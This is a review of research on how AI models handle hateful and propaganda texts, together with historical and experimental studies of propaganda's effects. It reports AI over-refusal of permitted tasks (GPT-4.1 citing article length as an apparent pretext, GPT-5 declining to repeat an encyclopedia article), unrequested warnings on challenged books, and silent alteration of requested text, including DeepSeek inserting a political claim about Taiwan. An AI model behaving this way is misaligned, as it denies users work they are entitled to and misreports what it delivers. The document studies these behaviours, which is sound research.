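Repeating a text the user has just supplied is an easier task for a model. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social and political topics. Their system, AI Watchman, put the words "repeat after me" before each article and sent it to several models about every two weeks in the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the time, the Chinese model DeepSeek about 2.5 percent and GPT-5 1.2 percent.

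Most of the drop in over-refusal from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 comes from fewer refusals that cited the article's length. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8 percent of its refusals, and GPT-5 in 5.2 percent. Without those cases, both models refused a little over 1 percent of the time. The researchers doubt that length was always the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of the Uyghurs, citing its length, yet it repeated longer articles in more than 380 instances. Some of these refusals may therefore have been about the subject.

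GPT-5 also declined to repeat the article "Ethnic stereotype", citing its derogatory stereotypes about protected groups, and offered a neutral summary. The article reports those stereotypes to discuss them, which OpenAI's rules allow, and the user already had the text. This over-refusal repeats the confusion of use and mention that Gligorić and colleagues found in older models.

The researchers did not count answers that failed without an open refusal, so the 1.2 percent figure for GPT-5 is a minimum failure rate. Some models gave a summary instead of the requested text, removed passages, or stopped partway and offered to continue. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek wrote that the island is an "inalienable part of China". An archivist can work around a refusal but may unknowingly catalogue a silently altered transcription as the original.

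The same request could also get different answers on different days. In September 2025 both OpenAI models began refusing more of the articles about abortion. To see whether this was chance, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 "Anti-abortion movements", an article it had never refused, another 100 times, and it refused 75 times. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused an article on skilled workers. An auditor who sends a borderline text only once can easily record the wrong result, and two teachers who make the same request on the same afternoon may reach opposite conclusions about the model's policy.

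### Refusing to clean up hate speech

Wikipedia articles and Osman's memoir contain little raw hatred. By contrast, in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models tens of thousands of abusive English posts and told them to detoxify each one while preserving its meaning. Because detoxifying a post is meant to make it less hateful, the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7 to 32.5 percent, depending on the model and the collection of posts.

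An answer also counted as a refusal if the model rewrote the post but added moral advice. That makes sense for a moderation tool, which has to output only the cleaned-up post. But the highest refusal rates may partly reflect added advice rather than failure to rewrite the post, and by the same standard a translation with critical notes might count as a refusal.

Models refused hateful posts about some targets more often than others. Im and colleagues measured this by dividing each target's share of the refusals by its share of all posts. Hatred based on nationality scored 1.63, so if such posts made up 10 percent of a collection, they would make up about 16 percent of the refusals. Religion scored 1.49, political ideology 1.36 and gender 0.81. Swearing mattered less. In the collection with the most refusals, only about a fifth of the refused posts contained a swear word.

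Nationality, religion and politics are also the main subjects of historical propaganda, so models like these might refuse an antisemitic leaflet more readily than a misogynistic one. The ratios are not enough to show this, because they aren't adjusted for how toxic the posts were, and the models generally refused more toxic posts more often. The nine models are also weak by current standards. They include GPT-3.5, and most of the others are small models that anyone can download.

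### Questions about challenged books

AI models rarely refuse questions about a controversial book when the answer doesn't require its text. For *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books in February 2026. Half of the books had drawn formal complaints at American schools or libraries, including *Beloved*, *1984* and *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick. The other half, including *Jane Eyre*, matched them in period and genre but had no recorded complaint. The models refused in 30 of 40,800 responses, or 0.07 percent.

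Yu and colleagues conclude that models now moderate sensitive but legal content through warnings, and that refusal plays little part. That conclusion is reasonable for these books, but developers have little reason to make a model refuse to discuss *Beloved*, so the result doesn't show how models handle a request for a chapter of *Mein Kampf* or a terrorist's manifesto.

| Audit | What the model had to do | Models | Not done, by each audit's own count |
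|---|---|---|---|
| Tekgürler | Translate a memoir | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19 to 23 percent |
| Dai and colleagues | Repeat a Wikipedia article | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek | 1.2 to 3.9 percent |
| Im and colleagues | Rewrite abusive posts politely | Nine, mostly small | 2.7 to 32.5 percent |
| Yu and colleagues | Answer questions about a book | Six, from 2024 and 2025 | 0.07 percent |

The rates are higher where the request contains violent or hateful wording. But the models also differ from row to row, so the table can't prove that the wording is the cause. A proper test would send one current model a description of a leaflet, a short quotation from it and the whole text, each with the same instruction.

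### Warnings that follow a book's reputation

Across the six models, 44.6 percent of answers about the challenged books contained warning language, such as "mature content" or "explicit", compared with 33.3 percent for the other books. The gap was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 8.4 percentage points, and largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 15.3.

The gap in warnings between challenged and unchallenged books depended even more on the question. It was 2.7 points for plot summaries and 13.5 points when a parent asked whether to let a 14-year-old read the book. It was largest, at 19 points, when the request was for "a neutral library catalog note" explaining why the book "has been challenged or restricted in some places". A question about the book's most controversial or explicit scenes produced more warnings for the unchallenged books, by 1.5 points.

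The 19-point gap is weak evidence of caution, because Yu and colleagues used software that looked for certain phrases. If the user asks why people challenged a novel and the model correctly answers that parents objected to explicit scenes, the software can count that answer as a warning. If nobody challenged the book, the model has no objections to report. People who checked a tenth of the automatic labels agreed with 94 percent of them, but they may have confirmed only that a phrase was present, not whether the model was warning the reader or reporting someone else's complaint. The gap for the parent's question is more convincing because the question doesn't mention a controversy.

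A warning can be unfair to a book even when it is accurate. News stories and library reports link challenged titles with words like "explicit", and a model trained on them may apply those words to a book regardless of its contents. If a reader asks about *And Tango Makes Three* and the model warns of mature themes, it presents the complainants' opinion as a fact about the book. Such a warning gives no evidence that the reader could check, unlike the notes in the Munich edition of *Mein Kampf*.

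The list of books limits what the audit can show about hateful texts, because a model that warns too often about novels might still warn too little about propaganda. American complaints mostly concern sex, LGBTQ themes and race. Only 10 percent of the challenged books were on the list for political reasons, and the examples Yu and colleagues name from that group are novels such as *Animal Farm*.

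### Measuring exaggeration

Yu and colleagues also tried to measure whether the models exaggerate how much sexual content the challenged books contain. They used a formula from research on stereotypes:

M = (1 + γ) × C − γ × U

Gamma (γ) measures exaggeration and equals (M − C) ÷ (C − U), where M is the share of answers about challenged books that mention sexual content, C is the share of challenged books that contain it, and U is the share of other books that do. If γ is zero, the models mention sexual content exactly as often as it occurs in the challenged books.

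The researchers used the complaint records and a check of a fifth of the books to estimate that C is 0.65 and U is 0.05. GPT-4o mentioned sexual content in about 97 percent of its answers about challenged books, so its γ is 0.32 ÷ 0.60, or 0.53. Claude mentioned it in about 78 percent, so its γ is 0.13 ÷ 0.60, or 0.22. By this measure, GPT-4o exaggerated more than twice as much as Claude.

But the formula leaves out what the models said about the other books. On average, the six models mentioned sexual content in 44.5 percent of their answers about those books, although only about 5 percent of the books contain any. For challenged books, the average was 87.5 percent. The gap between the two groups was therefore 43 points in the models' answers, compared with 60 points in the books themselves. The answers understated the difference between the groups, whereas a stereotype would exaggerate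 it. Either the models mentioned sex too often for both groups, or the software counted too many mentions. It may, for example, have counted sentences assuring a parent that a book such as *Jane Eyre* contains no sexual content.

### Whether the notes are true

An annotation makes specific claims, so it is more likely than a vague warning to be false. A 2024 UNESCO report on AI and the Holocaust gives examples of serious errors by chatbots. ChatGPT described a Nazi campaign of mass drownings that never took place, and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, made up quotations from witnesses. Invented quotations would defeat the purpose of quoting victims beside propaganda. The report did not estimate how common such errors were.

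Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, have since measured how often five small and mid-sized models give answers closer to the scholarly account of a contested event. They chose 500 events from 45 countries and regions and wrote two short accounts of each, one that follows mainstream scholarship and a distorted one that a government or movement has promoted. They then asked the models about each event in 11 formats, including a textbook passage, a speech and a museum label. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account or the distorted one.

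With neutral questions, failure rates on this test ranged from 10.6 percent for Grok 3 mini to 31.6 percent for Mistral 7B. Only 0.8 to 4.2 percent of the failures endorsed the distorted version outright. Most either treated the two accounts as equally valid or softened the facts, which might mean calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Softening made up 54.5 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's failures, or roughly 6 percent of all its answers.

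Softening is hard to catch because every sentence can be true. A teacher who checks the dates and names in a model's note will find them correct and may not notice that the note omits who did the killing. Museum labels, social media posts, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had some of the worst results, while fact checks, textbook passages and answers in a structured data format did best. Debate arguments are a doubtful case because the format calls for both sides. The result for museum labels matters more here because many people would ask a model for a short label to put beside a hateful document. A request with separate fields for the author, the victims and the false claims might work better.

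One of the labels described an invented accident. The model was prompted to write a museum label on a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, which was the Kyshtym disaster, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded and contaminated villages in the Urals. The model wrote instead about a burst dam that killed hundreds of people, and included a river and an exact date. It had to guess because the prompt didn't name the disaster, but the label gave no indication that it was a guess.

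The rates are uncertain. One judge put GPT-4.1 mini's failure rate at 8 percent and another at 28 percent, although all three judges ranked Grok 3 mini best and Mistral 7B worst. No professional historian helped write the accounts or judge the answers. Five people checked 30 answers and often disagreed among themselves, although the judges' majority verdict usually matched theirs. Failures were fairly uncommon for Germany, at 11.4 percent, which may reflect how thoroughly historians have documented Nazi crimes. Models might do worse with propaganda from a less studied regime.

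### Whether the notes answer the passage

An annotation can be true but too generic to address the text, like a stock phrase that would fit any Nazi leaflet. None of these audits gave a model a piece of propaganda and checked whether its comments addressed each claim. The closest is a test by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports on more than 25,000 chats from August to October 2025. Human and AI evaluators scored how well each model detected and countered three kinds of material, which ADL calls anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Gizmodo reports that Grok came last. The models generally handled old claims, such as Jewish control of the media, better than extremist material.

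Models also did best on survey questions, which ask whether they agree with a statement, and worst on document summaries. Some models supplied arguments for hateful theories, such as the theory that Jews control finance, without giving counterarguments or indicating that the theories are harmful. This suggests that a model can reject a claim when asked about it directly but repeat it without comment when it appears in a document, which matters here because people who want help with source material mostly bring documents.

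In its scoring, ADL expects a model to counter the claims it summarizes. This protects a pupil who has found a pamphlet online, but a content moderator may want only a faithful account of what the pamphlet claims, and a model that gave only that would lose points. One of the testers told Jewish Journal that a bare "Sorry, I can't help" did not earn full credit either. The score also depends on ADL's view of when hostility to Zionism is antisemitic, a view many people dispute.

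A text's wording can also mislead a model. Ortu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models usually preferred accurate summaries but failed to reject inaccurate ones whose words appeared in the source. This is a particular danger with propaganda, because its phrases are deliberately inaccurate. Ortu and colleagues also cite research on the war in Ukraine in which models picked up false claims from reputable articles that had quoted them only to debunk them.

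### The same question in Persian

People often ask a model about a foreign text in their own language, so a good note in English doesn't help many of them. ADL's *Lost in Translation* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with eight questions in English and Persian in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. All four models rejected antisemitic ideas less clearly in Persian.

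One question was whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini's English answers described the word as an antisemitic trope. Its Persian answers mostly treated it as a question about national interests and military strategy, and one noted only that the word often describes "negative moral characteristics". The Persian term is a common insult, so Persian training texts will contain many uses of it and few objections to it. The Munich editors faced a similar problem with *Rassenschande*.

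When asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok answered in English that there was no credible evidence for this and that the phrase echoed conspiracy theories. One Persian answer said Trump was not a puppet "in the strictest sense", which readers could take to mean the theory was a little overstated.

The difference in sources was even clearer. ADL extracted nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. Some of the sources chatbots cited were of little value, though, such as Grok's citations of users of the social network X, including one who runs a *Star Trek* fan account.

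ADL concludes that every model failed, but its study is less exact than that suggests. It says it collected 800 answers, but asking four models eight questions ten times in two languages would produce 640. ADL had Gemini translate the Persian answers into English and asked a native speaker to review only 20 of them, so some of the vagueness may have come from the translation. It gives examples and general descriptions but no scores. Even so, translation can't explain the missing links or the outdated answers about the war, and the models ADL tested were much newer than those in most of the other audits.

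### Whether the notes survive an insistent user

In a second test, Ortu and colleagues used prompts that openly asked for the distorted version of each event, for example in a post defending a country against "false accusations". The five models' failure rates rose to between 80.7 and 96.9 percent. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rate, at 80.7 percent, up from 11.5 percent with neutral questions.

These prompts asked for new propaganda, not source material. A model that writes one side of an argument on request may still be able to state the facts, as a pupil in a debating club can. But the answers rarely included the facts when the user had asked for something else. A model that complies so easily might also rewrite a note on a massacre if the user called the note biased.

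The most important test for annotation would take several turns. An auditor would ask for a passage with notes, then tell the model that a correct note is wrong, then ask for more "balanced" notes, and finally ask for the text without any. The auditor could count the correct notes that remain after each turn. The last request would need separate scoring because a model can legitimately remove notes, but never replace a true one with a false one.

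### Extremist text in the training data

Hateful documents also appear in the data used to train models. Nikolaev and Mattheis searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, a public collection of about 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that researchers use to train the OLMo family of open models. They had several language models flag extremist documents under three definitions, then had GPT-4o mini check the flagged documents. Gemma 4, the most cautious of the first models, flagged 217 documents that GPT-4o mini confirmed, about one in every 920 sampled.

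Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that had passed. Ten were extremist, nine of them from the far right, including two that called for violence. Another six were hate speech without a recognisable extremist narrative, and the other 14 were neither. If the same proportions held for all 217 documents, about one document in 1,700 would be extremist or hateful. Thirty texts are too few for a precise figure, and the method cannot count documents that the first models missed. But Dolma is so large that the researchers estimate it probably holds hundreds of thousands of such documents.

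Much of Dolma comes from widely used collections of web pages, so Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models were trained on the same documents. If so, refusing a user's request keeps a hateful text out of one answer but doesn't remove whatever the model learned from such texts. This doesn't show that the model holds extremist views or can recite the documents, because the researchers counted texts in a collection and did not test how models trained on them behave. Developers also train their models further after this initial training, partly to change how they respond to such material.

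None of the 30 documents contained a jihadist narrative. The researchers suggest that platforms may remove jihadist material more strictly because governments' lists of banned terrorist organisations focus on jihadist groups. A model may therefore have been trained on much more far-right than jihadist propaganda, and might recognise a white supremacist's code words but miss an allusion in an Islamic State magazine. This is only a possibility because the sample was so small.

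Deleting every document that the software flags would also remove text that a model needs. Four of the 30 documents were news reports about extremists or terrorism, and one was an argument against extremism. The software had again misclassified text about extremism as extremist text. Without these documents, a model would have fewer examples of how reporters and critics explain extremist material, and a user who wants an annotated leaflet is asking for that kind of explanation.

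## Studies of propaganda that reached people without context

Notes on a hateful text can prevent only the harm the text would do without them. Researchers have tried to measure that harm for a 1915 American film and for German radio in the 1930s, both of which reached millions of people.

*The Birth of a Nation*, D. W. Griffith's three-hour silent epic about the Civil War and its aftermath, portrays Black men as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as the rescuers of white women. The economist Ang (2023) estimates that about a fifth of white American adults saw it within two years. Griffith presented the film as history, and all the context audiences got supported that claim. A title card quotes Woodrow Wilson praising the Klan, and Griffith reportedly offered $10,000 to anyone who could find a factual error.

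### An afternoon at the cinema in Crystal Lake

A version with sound returned to cinemas in 1931. In *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, Peterson and Thurstone (1933) tested it on 434 pupils in grades six to twelve in Crystal Lake, Illinois, a town of 3,700 people with no Black residents. The pupils answered a questionnaire on 18 May, saw the film at a special matinee a week later, and answered the questionnaire again the next day.

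It listed 24 statements about Black people, each with a value, hidden from the pupils, between 0 (most hostile) and 11 (most favourable). "By nature the Negro and the white man are equal" had a value of 10, and a demand for segregated schools had 2.7. A pupil's score was the median value of the statements he or she agreed with.

The average score fell by 1.48 steps after the film, from 7.46 to just under 6. This was the largest change in any of the book's experiments, at about 17 standard errors in modern terms, so chance cannot explain it. The average was still slightly above the middle of the scale, so the group had moved from friendly to lukewarm, although some pupils may have moved much further.

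Peterson and Thurstone questioned 350 of the pupils again that October, five months after the screening. They measured persistence by dividing the change that remained by the original change:

share remaining = (M₁ − M₃) ÷ (M₁ − M₂)

Among 350 pupils in Crystal Lake, 62 percent of the change in average score measured the day after the film remained months later. If these pupils had at first changed as much as the whole group, they were still about 0.9 steps less favourable than before the film.

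A modern experiment would have included similar pupils who did not see the film. The next-day result is still partly credible without them, because the same procedure showed no measurable change after two crime films, *Hide Out* and *Alibi*. Answering similar questions twice evidently doesn't shift attitudes by itself. But the pupils wrote their names on the forms, and their school had helped to arrange the outing. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected, or assumed that the school approved of the film.

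The October result is less secure. In another Illinois town, Paxton, pupils became 0.6 steps less favourable to war after watching *All Quiet on the Western Front*. Months later they had moved 0.9 steps the other way and were more favourable to war than before they saw it. The researchers suspected other propaganda but could not identify it. This unexplained shift was as large as the effect that remained in Crystal Lake.

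One film could also make pupils more tolerant. *Son of the Gods*, which presents Chinese characters sympathetically, shifted the attitudes of 117 pupils in Geneva, Illinois, by 1.31 steps in a favourable direction, and 62 percent of that change remained after five months. This suggests that stories about a group's members can improve attitudes towards the group as well as frighten people, but the researchers did not test whether such a film could undo the damage from a hostile one.

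### Following the film from county to county

Questionnaires can't show whether people act on what they have seen. Ang therefore looked for changes in racial violence and Klan membership as the original film toured the United States between 1915 and 1919. Few theatres could hold its projection equipment and orchestra, so travelling companies took it from town to town. Ang used thousands of newspaper advertisements and reports in a trade magazine to establish when the film first reached each of 621 counties.

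Ang's first comparison is between violence in each county in the weeks before and after the film arrived, adjusting for statewide changes over the same period. A county that had always been violent doesn't distort the result, because its earlier weeks were violent too. The method assumes that, without the film, violence would have followed the same trend in the counties that showed it and those that didn't.

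In the first month after the film's arrival, the weekly chance of a lynching in a given county rose by 0.0011, compared with an average of 0.0003. Ang describes this as a roughly fourfold increase. Ang's "month" lasts five weeks, so the increase amounts to three or four additional lynchings across all 621 counties. The estimated chance of a race riot rose in about the same proportion.

Such small numbers make the results imprecise. If the film had no effect, chance would produce estimates this far from zero about 6 percent of the time for lynchings and about 30 percent of the time for riots. Ang also gave the counties false arrival dates 500 times. Only two trials produced a larger rise in lynchings than the real dates did, but 37 produced a larger rise in riots. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for lynchings and weak for riots. Violence did not noticeably increase after screenings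 of *Mickey*, a comedy that sold even more tickets, so crowded cinemas alone are unlikely to explain the violence.

The second comparison is between counties. The original Klan had dissolved in the 1870s. William J. Simmons founded a new one in November 1915 and advertised for members beside the film's showtimes in Atlanta. By 1930, a Klan chapter had formed in 56 percent of the counties that had shown the film, compared with 25 percent of the others. But distributors preferred large, prosperous towns, which could have differed in other ways that affected whether a chapter formed.

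To deal with this, Ang used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a county got the film but has no other connection with the Klan. The instrument was whether the county already had a theatre in 1914. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of the film = difference in Klan chapters ÷ difference in screenings

Both differences are between counties with and without a theatre. Suppose, using invented figures, that a theatre made a screening 30 percentage points more likely and a Klan chapter 20 points more likely. Per 100 counties, that is 30 extra screenings and 20 extra chapters. If theatres affected Klan chapters only by showing the film, a screening raised the chance of a chapter by about 67 points. Ang's actual estimate, which also adjusts for population, literacy, newspapers and past racial violence, is 66 points.

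That is about twice the raw gap of 31 points. Ang thinks missing advertisements partly explain the difference, because a county that showed the film but left no record counts as one that didn't show it. This error makes the raw gap too small and can make the instrumental estimate too large, so the true effect may lie between them. Ang's estimates of how many Klansmen the film added range from about one million to more than 1.5 million. The higher figure implies roughly one recruit for every six white, native-born men who saw the film, but it comes from a state-level estimate that is not statistically significant at the usual level.

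The instrument fails if theatres attracted the Klan for reasons unrelated to the film. For example, recruiters would have preferred towns big enough to have a theatre. Ang checked this in Kansas, where the governor banned the film until the mid-1920s, and found that counties with theatres were not significantly more likely to get a Klan chapter. Counties whose first theatre opened after 1918 were also no more likely to have a chapter. These are good checks, but Kansas has only 105 counties, too few to rule out a modest connection.

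Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, calls Ang's analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. The film could have contributed even if those explanations are right. But Ang's own data include only five chapters before the end of 1919, when the tour was over, and 1,047 by 1925. The Klan created a department to recruit members in June 1920. The film produced hardly any chapters without recruiters, though it may have made their work much easier.

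A second study, *Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023), examined how the same film spread the Lost Cause, a racist retelling of the Civil War that made heroes of the Confederates. According to Ang, the study found that newspapers wrote more about reconciliation between North and South and used the phrase "White Americans" more often. If so, the film's influence also reached people who hadn't seen it.

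Ang also finds effects a century later. Between 2000 and 2018, counties that had shown the film had an estimated 1.2 more hate crimes per 100,000 residents each year than counties that had not. Other differences between the two groups had a hundred years to influence this figure, so it deserves less confidence than the results from the 1910s and 1920s.

### Nazi radio and existing prejudice

German radio went from opposing the Nazis to supporting them, which helps researchers separate the effect of its message from the effect of having radio at all. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places where people could receive it with places where reception was poor. Reception depended largely on the position and power of the transmitters and on the terrain between them and listeners, which local voters did not control.

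Under the Weimar Republic, the government broadcast political news that favoured its own side, and Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations began broadcasting Nazi propaganda. By the election on 5 March, access to radio was increasing Nazi support. Places with good reception may have differed from the rest in wealth or education, but this is unlikely to explain the reversal, because those differences could hardly have changed so much in five weeks.

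Nazi broadcasts later helped the party enrol members and encouraged ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. But the effect of antisemitic propaganda varied by place. It was strongest where antisemitism had a long history, which the researchers traced as far back as medieval pogroms. In places with little such history, radio reduced hostile acts. A national average would have hidden this, because increases in some towns would have cancelled out decreases in others. The comparison is between towns, so it can't show how a prejudiced person in a tolerant town responded.

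The American results are more mixed. Ang finds that the film increased the number of Klan chapters by similar amounts in counties with and without a history of racial violence. But lynchings and riots after a screening happened mostly in places with more past violence, and the film's effect on Klan chapters lasted into the 1960s only in those places. Existing prejudice apparently mattered less for joining the Klan, which advertised itself as "a high class order", than for taking part in a lynching or riot.

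The Crystal Lake result is harder to reconcile with the German pattern. The pupils there were fairly friendly towards Black people before the film, yet their attitudes shifted more than those of any other group in the book. One possible reason is that most had never met a Black person and knew little that could contradict what they saw. German adults in 1933 had heard opposing views for years and knew who now controlled the radio. If so, a note that supplies missing facts should help most when the reader knows little about the people under attack.

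### Attackers who cite earlier manifestos

Evidence about recent manifestos comes mostly from the small number of readers who became violent. The attackers at the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026 left a manifesto. Montclair State University's *San Diego Mosque Shooters' Manifesto Includes 38 References to Mass Shooters* reports that the manifesto names the Christchurch and Buffalo gunmen as "the biggest catalyst towards my radicalization". The manifesto also imitates the form and content of the Buffalo document.

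This shows that the attackers knew the earlier texts and wanted to join the series, but not that they would have been peaceful if they hadn't read them. Attackers have a reason to claim famous predecessors, and nobody counted the people who read the same texts and didn't attack anyone.

A month later, Galloway and Perry (2026) argued in *Why We Don't Share Extremist Manifestos* that a Canadian media website should not have distributed the manifesto of a gunman in Montreal. They did not measure what readers did, which would be hard to do with ordinary research methods. If one reader in a million turned to murder, a survey of 5,000 readers would almost certainly find no such reader, but the harm would still be terrible. That possibility is a stronger reason to withhold a recent attacker's manifesto than any average change in attitudes.

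One recent study does have a comparison group, though it concerns public reaction to a killing, not to a manifesto. *The Mangione Effect* examines American opinion around the assassination of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, after which some people celebrated the suspect, Luigi Mangione, as a folk hero. According to PsyPost's *The folk hero narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats' support for violence*, the killing and the arrest both happened during a survey, so researchers could compare people who answered just before each event with people who answered just after. Respondents read an invented news story about a man attacking a political opponent with a baseball bat and rated it on scales from 0 to 10. Democrats became more supportive of violence against Republicans. Because people learned about the case through the news and other people's reactions,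 the result is better evidence about the effect of public admiration for an attacker than about the effect of anything the attacker wrote.

### From a full cinema to a single reader

A chatbot answers one person at a time, which removes part of what made the film dangerous. White audiences in 1915 cheered when the Klan rode in, so every viewer could see how many neighbours approved. Ang thinks screenings may have helped existing racists find one another. Someone reading a translated leaflet at home can't see whether others approve unless they post it where people can respond. Notes would have done little to counter the cheering, because they can correct a work's claims but not what viewers learn about their neighbours.

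The film's viewers also differ from people who ask a model for a Nazi leaflet. The film's advertisements promised 3,000 horses and didn't mention race, so many viewers must have come for the spectacle, while people who ask for the leaflet have chosen it for its subject. If their responses vary as much as those of German towns did, the same leaflet could disgust most of them and encourage a few, and the average response would look harmless.

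The largest effects occurred where an organisation was ready to exploit them, such as the Klan, which had recruiters, or the Nazis, who controlled a state. Someone who reads a leaflet from 1936 today has no local branch to join, so the American and German figures are a poor guide to its current danger. They are more relevant to propaganda from a group that is still recruiting. The Christchurch manifesto falls somewhere in between, since it belongs to no party but still has imitators.

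Film and radio may also influence people more than print does. Griffith adapted *The Birth of a Nation* from a novel, *The Clansman*, which had been on sale since 1905 without bringing back the Klan. That is suggestive, but the Klan's revival also followed the lynching of Leo Frank, a Jewish factory manager, in August 1915. None of these studies compared the effects of the same message on screen and on paper.

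None of these studies included a contextualized version either. Peterson and Thurstone could have had a teacher discuss the film with half the pupils, as a speaker does at screenings of Germany's reserved films. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, protested against the film in several American cities, so some audiences had probably heard objections before seeing it, but Ang's comparisons don't separate those cities from other places. Weimar radio comes closest, because it broadcast the government's case while the Nazis were campaigning, but listeners heard it as a rival source of news rather than a reply attached to a Nazi speech. Only randomized experiments have tested that kind of reply directly.

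## Experiments on extremist speech with and without a challenge

The experiment closest to the choice a model faces used short audio recordings. Bolet and Foos (2025), in *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, surveyed nationally representative samples of 5,062 Australians and 5,482 Britons. Some heard a weather report, and others heard a real interview with an extreme-right activist. In Britain, a third group heard the interview with the interviewer's objections left in. These three conditions roughly match refusing, providing the text alone, and providing it with context, although nobody in the study read a document or used a chatbot.

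### Two interviews and a weather report

The Australian recording came from an August 2018 Sky News interview with Blair Cottrell, the former leader of the United Patriots Front. Cottrell wanted to keep out immigrants who were "too culturally dissimilar" and associated Africans with violent crime. The interviewer did not object to any of this and wished him luck. Sky News withdrew the interview within hours and apologised.

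The British recording came from an interview the following month with Tommy Robinson, co-founder of the English Defence League, an anti-Islam movement. Robinson wanted to temporarily stop the building of mosques, and said that a travel ban like Donald Trump's would have prevented murders by refugees. This interviewer did object, so the researchers could make a second version by cutting out the objections. Each recording lasted at most two and a half minutes, and participants could not skip any part. An announcer attributed each one either to Sky News or to the announcer's own YouTube channel.

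Participants then answered questions about the three effects that matter for annotation. They rated their agreement with statements from the interview, such as "Most Muslim refugees are terrorists", guessed what percentage of the public agreed with each, and rated the activist's respectability. The people who had heard only the weather saw the same statements in the questionnaire, so the experiment measures the effect of hearing the recording beyond that of just reading the claims.

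### What the objections changed

| What Britons heard | Average agreement (0 to 100) | Average guess at public agreement | Called Robinson respectable | Called him not respectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | 34 | 34 percent | 36 to 37 percent | 44 to 45 percent |
| Interview without objections | 38 | 40 percent | 34 percent | 60 percent |
| Interview with objections | 34 | 36 percent | 27 percent | 67 to 68 percent |

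The interviews without objections raised agreement by 3 to 5 points, depending on the country and the statistical model. This is a change in the average score, so it doesn't mean that 3 to 5 percent of listeners changed their minds. Many people may have changed their views slightly, or a few may have changed theirs a lot. Bolet and Foos overlook this when they suggest that the Cottrell interview might have shifted about 2,000 of its roughly 50,000 viewers.

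When Britons heard the objections too, their agreement was no higher than the weather group's. The margin of error is about 2 points either way, so there could still be a small effect, but not one as large as the unchallenged interview had.

The normalization effect was harder to eliminate. From a base of 34, Britons' guesses at how many others agreed rose by 6 points after the unchallenged interview and by 2 after the challenged one. The 2-point rise was barely statistically significant. In Australia, the unchallenged interview raised guesses by 2 to 3 points, but that figure is less reliable. The survey there ran in two waves, and the average guesses differed by 48 points between waves, according to a table in Bolet and Foos's 2023 working paper. Opinion is very unlikely to have shifted that much in fifteen months, so the waves probably recorded the answers differently.

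These numbers don't show whether the listeners' guesses became less accurate, because an average agreement score of 34 is not the same as 34 percent of people agreeing.

Bolet and Foos write that listeners who heard the objections were about 9 points less likely to find Robinson respectable than those who heard the unchallenged interview. In their chart, that gap is only 7 points (27 percent versus 34 percent). It is 9 or 10 points only if those who heard the objections are compared with the weather group. The objections hurt him by either comparison, and even the unchallenged interview didn't help him, because most people who had been undecided about him turned against him.

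Cottrell made a much better impression than Robinson. In the weather groups, 87 percent of Australians had no opinion on whether Cottrell was respectable, and only about 10 percent said he was. Among those who heard him talk unchallenged for two and a half minutes, about half called him respectable, and a third or slightly more called him not respectable. Most listeners had not known of Cottrell before, whereas Robinson was already notorious. The author of a forgotten pamphlet is also unknown to most readers, so a model that supplies the pamphlet without comment may give them a good first impression of its author. Bolet and Foos did not test a challenged version of the Australian interview, so their experiment doesn't show how much of that impression an objection would have removed.

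### Knowing who is speaking is not enough

Bolet and Foos found no sign in people's opinions that extremists discredit themselves when they speak freely, as some people hope. Listeners with liberal attitudes did not move away from Robinson's or Cottrell's views, although the increase in agreement may have been somewhat larger among listeners with authoritarian attitudes.

About two-thirds of the British listeners who heard either interview with Robinson identified the speaker as a far-right activist, compared with about 8 percent of the weather group. But those who heard no objections still agreed more with his claims, which is evidence against relying on a one-line label.

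The objections had more effect than a label because they made listeners doubt particular claims. Compared with the weather group, listeners to the unchallenged interview rated two of Robinson's factual claims 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale of accuracy, and listeners to the challenged one rated them 0.15 points lower. Agreement with Robinson did not fall below the weather group's level, however; a listener can stop believing his statistics and still want fewer mosques.

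The supposed source of the recording made no clear difference to agreement or to guesses about the public, even though participants trusted Sky News more than a YouTube channel. This result is relevant to the complaint that the handsome volumes of the Munich *Mein Kampf* dignify their contents, since a respected broadcaster might also dignify what it airs. If anything, participants found Cottrell slightly less respectable when the recording was attributed to Sky News. But the announcer mentioned the source only briefly, at the beginning and end, while a reader sees a book's design throughout.

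### What the interviewer actually said

The transcripts in the working paper complicate the result because the two versions introduced Robinson differently. In the challenged version, the announcer said that others describe him as a neo-Nazi and a thug, and that he doesn't always get his facts right. In the unchallenged version, the announcer gave both his supporters' praise and his critics' insults. Because the introduction and the objections changed together, it is impossible to tell which had more effect, and that matters to an editor deciding between a preface and notes.

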